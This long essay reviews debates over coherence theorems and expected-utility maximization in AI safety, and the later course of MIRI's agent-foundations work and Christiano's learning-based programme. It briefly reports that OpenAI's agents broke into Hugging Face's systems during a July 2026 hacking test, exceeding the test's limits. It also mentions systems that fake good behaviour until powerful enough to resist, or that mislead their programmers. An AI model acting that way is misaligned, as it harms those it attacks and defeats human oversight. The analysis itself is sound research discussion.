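- **Ties.** An agent that values all states equally can do anything without contradicting its preferences. One reader noted that exact ties would almost never occur if values were drawn at random from a continuous range. Ngo's own suggestion was to rule out too much indifference, but someone then has to decide how much is too much.
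- **Beliefs.** An agent can only do what seems best given what it believes. The taxi passenger might believe that a prize awaits anyone who completes the loop. Unless people can restrict the agent to "reasonable" beliefs, some set of beliefs will justify whatever it does.
- **Changed circumstances.** Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The passenger arrives back in Berkeley slightly older and with new memories. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later, the second offer is technically different because the person now remembers the first.

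People ordinarily ignore differences like these, and the taxi example works because readers do too. But the axioms don't specify which differences to ignore. Ngo concluded that a meaningful version of the prediction would need so many informal conditions that the theorems would no longer support it. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement.

### Wei Dai's coarser outcomes

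In the discussion of Ngo's post, Wei Dai proposed a definition of "outcome" that falls between states and histories. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them.

Under Dai's definition, the twitching robot's sequence of left, right, right is the same outcome as right, left, right, since no engineer, market or training algorithm is likely to favor one order over the other. A utility function over these outcomes can't rank the robot's actual sequence above the alternatives, so Shah's construction fails. The taxi loop still counts as a loss, because many optimization processes do favor keeping the $150. The definition also suits the original argument, in which programmers or training remove waste because they detect it.

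But a function that values every outcome equally still fits the robot, so Dai's proposal also needs a limit on indifference. And it depends on facts about what engineers want and what markets and training algorithms reward. Ngo replied that once people argue from such facts, the coherence theorems don't add much.

A later reviewer of Shah's post thought that this undervalued the theorems, because almost everything uses limited resources. A bacterium swimming in search of food has to spend its energy efficiently, and coherence theorems could yield real predictions about how it swims, some of which might turn out to be wrong. Shah agreed about particular systems, where the scarce resource is usually obvious. He was objecting to a more abstract argument, in which we know only that a system is intelligent.

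### What the theorems assume

Shah and Ngo mostly assumed that the theorems exist and asked what they imply. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley checked whether the results that AI safety writers had cited prove the claim they were cited for, that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not prove the claim |
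|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms | Does not involve dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | The same kind of result, with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | Does not involve dominated strategies |
| Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Another result of the same kind | Does not involve dominated strategies |
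| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Does not involve preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets that guarantee a loss | Restrict beliefs only |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a chance | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

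The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the prediction. Its condition about probabilities matters because a maximizer that is certain it won't rain has no reason to prefer a tent with a roof to an otherwise identical tent without one. Choosing the roofless tent doesn't lower its expected utility, but the choice is dominated because it does worse if it rains. The theorem also assumes completeness, which is the more serious problem for the coherence argument.

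Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap by showing that agents who break the axioms lose out. According to the textbook chapter *Transitivity and Completeness*, people typically use these arguments to show what preferences an agent ought to have. AI safety writers instead used them to predict what preferences advanced machines will have. That prediction fails if a machine can avoid these losses without obeying the axioms, and Thornley thought he had found a way to do this.

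### An agent that cannot rank two options

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. His test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they have a preferential gap.

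Now consider an agent with three possible outcomes:

- **A:** the egg and $100
- **A−:** the egg alone
- **B:** the album

The agent prefers A to A− but ranks neither of them against B. No utility function fits these preferences. If u(B) is at least as high as u(A), then u(B) is higher than u(A−), so the agent should prefer B to A−. If u(B) is lower than u(A), the agent should prefer A to B.

Someone offers to swap the agent's A for B, and later to swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with the egg and $100 less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in a 2022 book.

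The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

A short proof shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and some option C. The rule could force a bad choice only if B is worse than A, so that the rule forbids B, and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. Since both remaining options are worse than A, an agent that had looked ahead would have kept A.

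An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, and it still isn't an expected-utility maximizer. We could describe it as maximizing a utility function over whole histories, including everything it has turned down, but Shah's construction shows that any behavior maximizes some function of that kind.

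This problem also undermines Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because they all assume completeness. Thornley suspects that older and less careful money-pump arguments have the same weakness. He traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility purely from an agent's need to avoid vulnerabilities. As Thornley reads it, Omohundro overlooks completeness, since preferences can have gaps even when they contain no loops.

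### Replies to Thornley

Shah thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He offered a simple theorem of his own, which derives a fact about preferences from the absence of a money pump. Suppose that no one can make money from an agent by sending it on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from Berkeley to San Francisco and from San Francisco to San Jose, it must refuse to return from San Jose to Berkeley unless it is paid. Otherwise someone could send it around the circle and collect its payments.

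Thornley accepted the proof, but it shows only that preferences have no loops, which is much weaker than showing that they fit a utility function. Shah in turn accepted that no theorem derives a utility function from avoiding dominated strategies alone. His own theorem assumes completeness by assuming that the agent has a price for every move.

The remaining dispute was about how writers summarize the theorems. Shah argued that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions, so nobody should have read the summaries as literally as Thornley did. He preferred that writers warn readers that the theorems assume an agent has preferences, which had been the point of his own post. Thornley thought a writer who meant the complete class theorem could easily have mentioned complete and transitive preferences. In either case, a reader who took the summaries literally would have believed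 something false.

A more substantial reply is that real agents can't always look ahead. The discussion of *Why Not Subagents* considers this objection to Thornley's proposal, which it calls the Caprice Rule. Suppose an agent with only the egg could swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg and $100. If it doesn't foresee the second offer, it may turn down the first and miss the $100. Short-sighted agents might therefore gain by filling the gaps in their preferences. But a short-sighted maximizer that values the album slightly less than the egg would also turn down the first swap and miss the $100. In this example, the loss comes from short sight, and having complete preferences doesn't prevent it.

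*Why Not Subagents?* examines another way an agent could come to have complete preferences. An earlier essay had described a market of traders, each of whom maximizes a utility function. The market can be impossible to exploit and still have incomplete preferences. Nate Soares objected that the traders would make contracts with one another until the market became a utility maximizer.

For example, this could happen in a committee of two members who can each veto any change. Using invented numbers, half of the proposed changes give the first member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and the other half do the reverse. If each member vetoes the changes that hurt them, nothing changes and both gain 0. If they agree beforehand to accept every change, each can expect to gain ½·3 + ½·(−1) = 1 per change, so both are better off. The committee then acts as if it were maximizing the sum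 of their utilities.

This gives an agent with internal conflicts a reason to settle them that doesn't depend on money pumps. It works only if the members can make binding agreements before they know which changes will come up. It also assumes that each member already has a utility function, which is harder to justify for the parts of a neural network.

Philosophers have also questioned the example of the egg and the album. A defender of completeness could say that the person is indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg with an extra dollar. But the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so their preferences would then break transitivity. The example therefore shows that either completeness or transitivity fails, but not which. The difference matters a great deal for a theory of rationality, but less for Thornley's argument, because a person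 who breaks either axiom has no utility function.

Outside AI safety, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has also defended rules that govern a whole sequence of choices, for people whose preferences are disorderly or even circular. She thinks such people also need a way to appraise options that doesn't reduce to preferences between them. One critic accepts the rules but argues that they make this separate appraisal less necessary than she believes.

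In May 2026 a writer on LessWrong combined Thornley's rule with the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. The program never tries to hack its way out of the game or upset its opponent, so in a sense it passes up chances to win, but it still plays far better than any human. The example suggests that a system can be very strong without preferences about everything in the world, though chess requires much less knowledge of the world than most jobs people want AI to do.

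Thornley's agent might still look like a maximizer to someone watching it. In the swap example it gives up A for the album and then refuses A−, as an agent that liked the album best would. An observer would notice the gap in its preferences only by seeing how it behaved after a different series of offers. Yudkowsky's claim about appearances therefore holds up better than the stronger claim that advanced agents will have complete preferences.

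### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace accepted that a coherent agent could logically do anything, but she thought people drew too much from this. An observer can always invent preferences that make an agent's behaviour look coherent, but Grace pointed out that whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. If the taxi passenger really cares about cities and money, it has still lost $150, even if an observer can explain its behaviour by supposing that it enjoys going in circles. The passenger and its designers therefore still have a reason to change its behaviour.

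On this view, coherence arguments describe a pressure that affects how agents behave. Grace concludes that if a system is moving towards expected-utility maximization, people can make probabilistic predictions about what it will do, even though logic alone doesn't rule out any behaviour.

An incoherent agent might not reform itself. The taxi passenger has to use its existing preferences to decide whether to give up one of them, and circular preferences can support almost any answer. Slightly inconsistent people seem to become more consistent with time, but it isn't obvious that a very different kind of mind would. Programmers and training algorithms don't face this problem, because they evaluate the agent by a separate standard.

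In a reply to Grace's post, Ngo pointed out that she had changed the definition of maximization. He and Shah had treated it as a pattern in behaviour, while her definition also refers to what happens inside the agent. He thought the argument needed to explain what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer more than it needed better evidence that advanced agents would be coherent maximizers. For a neural network, that explanation would have to identify which parts of the network are its preferences.

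Shah found Grace's argument reasonable for agents that already have some goals. They agreed that the pressure probably doesn't act on a system with no goals at all, such as the twitching robot. Neither knew how strong it is in other systems. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or stay weak until the system is almost entirely goal-directed. In a summary published two weeks after Grace's post, AI Impacts called the pressure "non-zero", but only for systems that start with some minimal level of goal-directedness.

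### The exchange of 2026

After July 2026 the argument resumed in the comments on Shah's post. A commenter who had written about the subject before thought Shah had missed the point of the money pump. The commenter's example was a version of the taxi trip, in which an agent pays a cent for each trade round a circle of fruits. Almost any training process that grades later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that go round in circles, and evolution does much the same to animals. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training on outcomes would remove that preference.

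The commenter added that this was why the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had succeeded in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities.

The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too disorganized to break out. That inference is reasonable, and the attack is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue results across many steps. It is weaker evidence that those systems satisfy the axioms, because Thornley's agent could also carry out a long plan even though it doesn't rank some pairs of outcomes.

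One reply divided the argument into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to it, then a highly competent agent will seek resources and resist interference.

According to this reply, Shah's point was that the second part doesn't work without the first. Training on outcomes is a good way to supply the first part, and AI companies already train their systems this way, but the coherence theorems don't cover training. The person replying expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but still thought it important that no theorem guarantees this, because the exceptions might help people build safer systems.

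Some other commenters thought that Shah's post was correct but that its title had misled readers into dismissing the danger. A defender of the title answered that "coherent" normally means doing well by the agent's own preferences, whatever they are about. If people redefine it as being good at bringing about future outcomes, coherence does imply goal-directedness, but mostly because the new definition already includes it.

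Mathematical work on training gives the commenter's claim limited support. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study systems that learn to predict sequences of actions and are then instructed to act as if they will reach a goal. They prove that retraining such a system on its own actions with reinforcement learning makes it less incoherent and earns it more reward. However, they use "incoherence" to mean a flaw in how these systems choose actions, not a violation of the preference axioms. Their result supports the idea that training can remove a kind of inconsistency that reduces reward, but it doesn't imply that training removes preferential gaps.

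### Where the two sides agree

Both sides now rely on a premise that the theorems don't supply. The 2026 commenter gets it from training on outcomes, Kosoy assumes it at the start, and the pressure Grace describes acts only on an agent that already has some goals. Shah doesn't object to these arguments as long as people state the premise. Daniel Filan, who shared the worry about goal-directed AI, recommended Shah's post because he thought it limited which arguments for that worry were valid.

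The critics accept that coherence matters for an agent that cares about outcomes and has limited resources, since it does worse if it spends those resources on trades that return it to where it started. Shah has said that knowing the coherence arguments changed how he makes some decisions. Thornley's objection still applies, because such an agent can avoid these losses without ranking every pair of outcomes.

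Researchers still disagree about how close advanced AI systems will come to caring only about outcomes, and whether people can build useful systems that also care about how they act. The answers depend on how developers train the systems and what they reward.

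## The case for working on learning systems, and how the two bets have fared

Even if Yudkowsky was right that advanced AI will come to look like an expected-utility maximizer, people who build it by training neural networks will mostly need to know how to train them well. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky ran, leaned toward this view when it examined MIRI's work in 2016 and 2017. Its reasons concerned whether the research would be useful to people building AI, and had little to do with coherence theorems.

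### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five of what it considered its best recent results to Open Philanthropy for review. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the review as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

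The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) produced transformative AI within 20 years.

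The sample was not a fair test of all of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to learn what an extra researcher would add, and it avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped write. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, the result it was proudest of, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, outsiders had no quick way to judge whether it had.

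A commenter later objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Another replied that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach, and that it was hard to name anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better. Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It would have recommended $1.5 million a year if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, but the grant was still MIRI's largest to date (MIRI 2016). A year later, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017), the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. One review could matter this much because so few people were qualified to write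 one. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions together, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

### Dewey's reservations

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) questioned the core of the agent-foundations agenda, doubting that agent theory would let people describe an advanced system well enough to trust it. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced system they could not describe that well.

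Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration. Dewey thought that if the theory was going to apply to advanced systems, some of it should already apply to current ones.

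He also saw two ways a correct theory could be useless. Engineers would have to approximate it to run it on a real computer, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Or the theory might describe a system accurately without explaining it. For example, a neural network that predicts its next input may approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but someone could know that and still not know how the network works or when it will fail.

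Few AI researchers supported the work, which Dewey took as evidence against it. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, which could explain some of this, but other topics it had promoted, such as corrigibility and teaching systems what people value, did attract academic researchers. As a counterexample to his own argument, Dewey cited MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy though few philosophers had taken it up. But he knew of philosophers who had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers.

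Finally, he thought other research was more promising, especially work on systems that learn to reason from people. He gave rough probabilities:

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| Agent theory will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature agent theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Mature agent theory would help significantly, given the other research people are likely to do | about 10% |
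| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising | about 75% |

Dewey treated the 10% as the figure that should guide decisions, and it was high enough that he wanted some of the work to continue. Hardly anyone else would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong. He would not lower the figure to 1%, because people he respected at MIRI disagreed with him.

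Much of his remaining hope for agent theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017. That has become less likely, since the most capable systems of 2026 are still neural networks, although developers now train them in more ways.

### Christiano's programme

Dewey's optimism about learning from people came largely from Christiano, who had written agent-foundations papers before changing direction. Christiano wanted to prepare for what he called prosaic AI, meaning advanced AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If such AI was possible, researchers could develop safety methods on existing systems and improve those methods as the systems grew.

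Christiano turned his idea of giving overseers AI assistants into a training method called iterated amplification. A person spends an hour on a task, and a system learns to do it in milliseconds. The person then uses many copies of that system as assistants on a harder task, and a new system learns to do what the whole group did. Repeating this process might produce systems that are far more capable than any human but still reason in ways people would endorse.

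Christiano did not think a system needed to start with a perfect model of human values. In a passage that Dewey quotes, he argues that a system with only a vague understanding of people could guess that its user would not approve of being killed. A system that started anywhere near the right values would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulation, so people could correct the remaining errors.

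This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's example of the smile-producing AI, which finds the strange cases where its goal is wrong. Dewey answered that a system trained to reason as people do would look for such cases only if people endorsed looking for them.

He also wanted these systems to notice unfamiliar situations and to check with a person before doing anything risky. If the lack of a deep theory left dangerous gaps, he expected some of them to show up as failures in weaker systems, where researchers could study them. He accepted that this might not work for a system that pretends to be well behaved until it is powerful enough to stop.

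In the comments, Wei Dai worried that an overseer might forbid some dangerous technique that a rival without an overseer would use, making the rival's AI more capable. Christiano wanted his systems to keep up with unsafe ones, but he said the approach did not strictly require it.

Another complaint was that Christiano's ideas looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with them. Christiano replied that his were easier to criticize because he was already writing code for them. He thought many of the problems with his approach would also arise in MIRI's. Solomonoff's predictor, like a neural network, can make dangerous mistakes in new situations. Both programmes also had to break thinking down into small, trusted steps, which people would carry out in his programme and a computer would carry out in MIRI's. He suggested concentrating on the problems they shared.

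### MIRI's answers to Dewey

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied under Dewey's post. He feared mistakes that seem minor at the start of a project but can be very hard to undo later, and he compared them to a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers have been dealing with the resulting security holes ever since.

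Soares didn't think AI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He expected most serious flaws to stop a system from working, or to make it misbehave so obviously that its developers would not release it. The developers might then know their system was misaligned but have no way to fix it in time. He thought a method for directing a system's reasoning at the right problem would be particularly hard to improvise at that stage.

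Soares cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents. Probability theory helps people justify and improve machine learning methods, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly. He thought AIXI had made little difference because it combined ideas the field was already using. The three precedents are good examples of theory that engineers found useful, but they don't meet Dewey's request for a case in which axioms had exposed or fixed a fault in an AI system.

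Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. In a further reply, MIRI explained that research problems usually had no simple link to particular failures. It predicted certain kinds of failure, such as systems that mislead their programmers, but expected a better general understanding to help with many of them at once. Basic science often works this way, but this approach also meant that an outsider could watch the research for years without seeing a result that would count against it.

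One commenter's main objection was the lack of experiments, but Dewey believed experiments were possible. AlphaGo faces a form of logical uncertainty because it has to estimate the outcome of calculations too long to finish, so theorists could try to explain how programs like it might fail.

Another commenter had a more modest hope for agent theory, that it might help with part of an AI system the way temporal logic helps with part of a program. When several processes in a computer edit the same data, they can overwrite one another's work or wait for one another forever. Engineers use temporal logic to specify exactly what should happen instead, for example that any process that needs a file will eventually get it. The logic doesn't design the program, but it makes one difficult part much easier to get right. Unlike MIRI, though, these engineers have working programs to apply their theory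 to.

### Is there a simple theory of rationality?

Dewey's doubts about axioms raise the broader question of whether rationality follows simple, exact laws, which Richard Ngo discussed in a 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*. He contrasted momentum, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws, with evolutionary fitness, which is a useful idea but depends on countless details of an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought that many people around MIRI expected rationality to be like momentum, and he was sceptical. He associated this outlook with the belief, among others, that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they do no clear harm.

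In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how to tell who was right. Ngo asked what successful predictions had come from expected utility theory. He argued that people had used evolution, a deep theory, to predict things they did not already know, and that if expected utility theory was equally deep, they should have been able to do the same with it.

Yudkowsky answered that its predictions are easy to overlook because people already know them from common sense. For example, people want some things more than others, and someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He thought the Apollo programme was stronger evidence than anything in economics, because people reached the Moon using an ability to plan that had evolved for life on the savanna.

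When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problems would by default give weights to outcomes and to the ways events could unfold. It would then roughly multiply these weights to decide how to divide its resources between competing plans.

Ngo was still uneasy, because people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two general optimizers to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up relying on some other untested theory. Both points are reasonable, and together they support using the theory as a guide while checking it against trained networks as soon as possible.

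Yudkowsky also described a mistake he had made in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He had focused on self-improvement as the way for AI to become much more powerful, and had not considered that people could make great progress simply by using far more computing power. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct, but other things had happened first. Ngo objected that the argument had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make it less relevant. The same objection applies to the theory of ideal agents if dangerous systems arrive before efficient ones.

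Ngo has since become much more favourable to agent theory. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he writes that he is excited about using it to align neural networks that companies would build anyway. He thinks both MIRI and Christiano assumed a theory of intelligence would mainly be useful for building a safe AI from scratch.

A reader of his related essay, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (August 2026), objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo appears to have replied that people could have thought the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A subject nobody understands looks messy whether or not it has a simple theory. Another commenter added that only a few people had seriously looked for a theory of intelligence, while a vast number had worked on improving deep learning.

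The argument from Newton and Darwin gives researchers a reason to keep looking, but it relies on famous successes. People remember much less about the fields where researchers looked for simple laws and found none, and the reply includes the concession that some fields have stayed messy.

### What happened to agent theory

MIRI did not follow either of its two agendas for long. In 2017 the researchers leading its machine-learning agenda left or went on leave, and it mostly dropped that work. Alongside agent foundations, it began a new project to find a way of producing systems that people could understand from the start, instead of training neural networks in the usual way. MIRI described the project in November 2018 but kept most of the results private, partly because they might help others build dangerous AI.

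In December 2020 MIRI announced that the project had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer hopeful enough about it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent-foundations researchers left the same year, and some continued the work independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

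By MIRI's account, it ran out of time rather than deciding that agent theory was the wrong subject. It had chosen its problems because they would matter however much time was left, but they could still be too hard to solve quickly.

People still disagree about what MIRI would have done with a finished theory. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, Wei Dai says that MIRI had planned around 2013 to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that he knows of no clear retraction until much later. Ngo suspects this overstates the plan. He also thinks MIRI chose a strategy that would do little harm if it failed, because it intended to understand agents before spending large amounts of money and computing power to build one. When it could not complete the theory, it had at least not built anything dangerous.

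A few researchers still work on agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, and John Wentworth studies whether different minds will arrive at the same concepts. Some insiders doubt that the field has much practical value. One is an early contributor whom the paper on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code cites for its main result. This contributor wrote under Ngo's retrospective that the field has little connection to the AI systems people are developing now, but still enjoys it as mathematics and philosophy.

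Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which came from MIRI but not from its core work on agent design, have the clearest parallel in current practice. AI developers sometimes have a model write several answers and keep the one with the best score, which is close to quantilizing with the model's ordinary answers as the base distribution. When developers train a model on human feedback, they also often penalize it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Engineers developed these methods independently of Taylor's work, so the methods are better evidence that she had identified a real problem than that her paper influenced anyone.

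### What happened to learning from people

Christiano joined OpenAI, where he and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers use its predictions as the reward for training the main system. The researchers first used this method to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models, which led to OpenAI's InstructGPT and to ChatGPT. Variants of the method are now standard in training models that the public uses.

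This is a clear success by the test Dewey set for agent theory, because the research applied to real systems and changed how they behave. But the companies adopted ordinary human feedback, a much simpler method than the iterated amplification Christiano had proposed. Amplification was supposed to help people judge work they couldn't understand, and ordinary feedback does not solve that problem. Ngo argues that the engineering quickly separated from the theory that had justified it, and that a far-sighted person who wanted only to make AI more capable would have done much the same work.

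He thinks the research has done harm. ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI, and safety researchers had developed the methods behind it. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, and cites a result in which raters preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger. That result shows how useful the method was, but not how long another company would have taken to release a popular chatbot without it.

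Agent theory avoided this problem mainly because nobody could use it to build anything. One commenter on Ngo's retrospective pointed out that a real scientific understanding of intelligence would probably also help people build more capable AI. Ngo accepted that he needed to explain why agent foundations would do more for safety than for capability.

Learning systems might also help with alignment research. In another of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI could make progress on alignment before it became dangerous. Ngo thought a system could understand the world better than people do without pursuing goals in it. His later write-up, *Ngo’s view on alignment difficulty*, begins with cases such as chess, where people had expected the winning program to need far more general intelligence than it did.

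Yudkowsky agreed that a system might prove difficult theorems without becoming a dangerous agent. He thought alignment research was different, because it would require the system to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He expected the ability to do this research to carry over to dangerous tasks, just as training a system to drive red cars also produces most of what it needs to drive blue ones.

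AI companies are now trying to build automated alignment researchers. This effort fits Ngo's position in 2021, but he has since become critical of it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his complaint that such work is very similar to research on making AI more capable. An automated researcher that can improve safety methods can probably improve other parts of an AI system too.

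Some researchers think current methods are working. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Both researchers are well informed, but their changes of opinion fit the behaviour of present models better than they predict the behaviour of much more capable ones.

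### Do trained models become more coherent?

Researchers can now test part of Yudkowsky's prediction on large networks. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of possible outcomes, asked which they preferred, and checked whether a single set of utilities could account for the answers. The fit was better for larger, more capable models. Circular preferences also became rarer, making up less than 1% of the cases tested in the largest models. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was closer to the average value of its outcomes.

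This is the most direct evidence for the prediction so far, and nobody designed the models to have utility functions. But the models had to choose one of two options each time, so the test does little to detect the gaps in preferences that Thornley described. A model that gives each answer half the time could be indifferent or have a gap, and only something like his test of slightly improving one option would show which. The main results also concern answers to questions, which may differ from what a model does over a long task.

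In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at models' mistakes instead. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same wrong answer each time, its error is systematic, whereas if it gives ten different wrong answers, its error is mostly random. The researchers defined a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from this random variation.

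They found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were often more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but in several experiments they were less coherent, especially on hard tasks. The researchers concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself.

The two studies measure different things, so their findings are compatible. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still lose track of a long task. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed a system like this in their first conversation. It could analyse experiments well for a few hours or days, but would forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. Ngo thought developers could end up with such a system if they never trained it to stay on course for longer. Yudkowsky warned that abilities can extend well beyond training conditions, citing a language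 model that handled passages about ten times as long as those it had trained on.

The study of preferences supports agent theory's description of where models are heading. The study of errors is a reason to work on the models themselves, since a theory of ideal agents doesn't predict which random mistakes a system will make on a difficult task. Researchers had to test trained models to get either result.

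The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is also mixed evidence. It suggests that training on human feedback did not keep OpenAI's agents within the limits of their test, the kind of failure that worried MIRI. But the people who had to stop them were working with trained neural networks.

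## How much of the agenda depended on the coherence argument

In the "Why These Problems?" section of MIRI's 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein gave practical reasons for their choices, such as how quickly people could make progress and how few others were trying. If coherence theorems led MIRI to study ideal agents, that section was an obvious place to say so, but Soares and Fallenstein did not appeal to one there or in their later defence of the agenda.

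Yudkowsky's fullest statements of the argument came afterwards. His Arbital articles date from about 2015 and 2016, he gave the Stanford talk in May 2016, and his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* reached LessWrong in 2019. But the idea was older. By 2008, Omohundro had argued that an agent must act according to a utility function to avoid wasting resources. Soares and Fallenstein cite his 2008 paper, but only for the narrower points that more resources help with nearly any goal and that agents have a reason to preserve their own preferences.

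Soares and Fallenstein started from expected utility but said it left too much unspecified. Even with an agent's preferences written as a utility function, someone calculating the expected utility of running the agent would still have to decide which possible worlds to consider, how likely each one is, and how to score the agent in each. Soares and Fallenstein never argued that a capable agent must have a utility function. They used the word "coherent" when discussing probabilities for logical statements, and they thought that no reasoner with limited powers could be fully coherent in that sense.

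*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, from 2012, also starts with an AI that already has a utility function. MIRI's researchers may have found the coherence argument so convincing that they saw no need to repeat it, or they may have used utility functions because economists and computer scientists already did. The documents fit both explanations, so the other reasons MIRI's researchers gave matter a great deal in judging how much the agenda depended on the argument.

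### The circuit board that became a radio

Soares and Fallenstein open their case for highly reliable agent design with an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best, to make an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal). The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts the engineers thought relevant.

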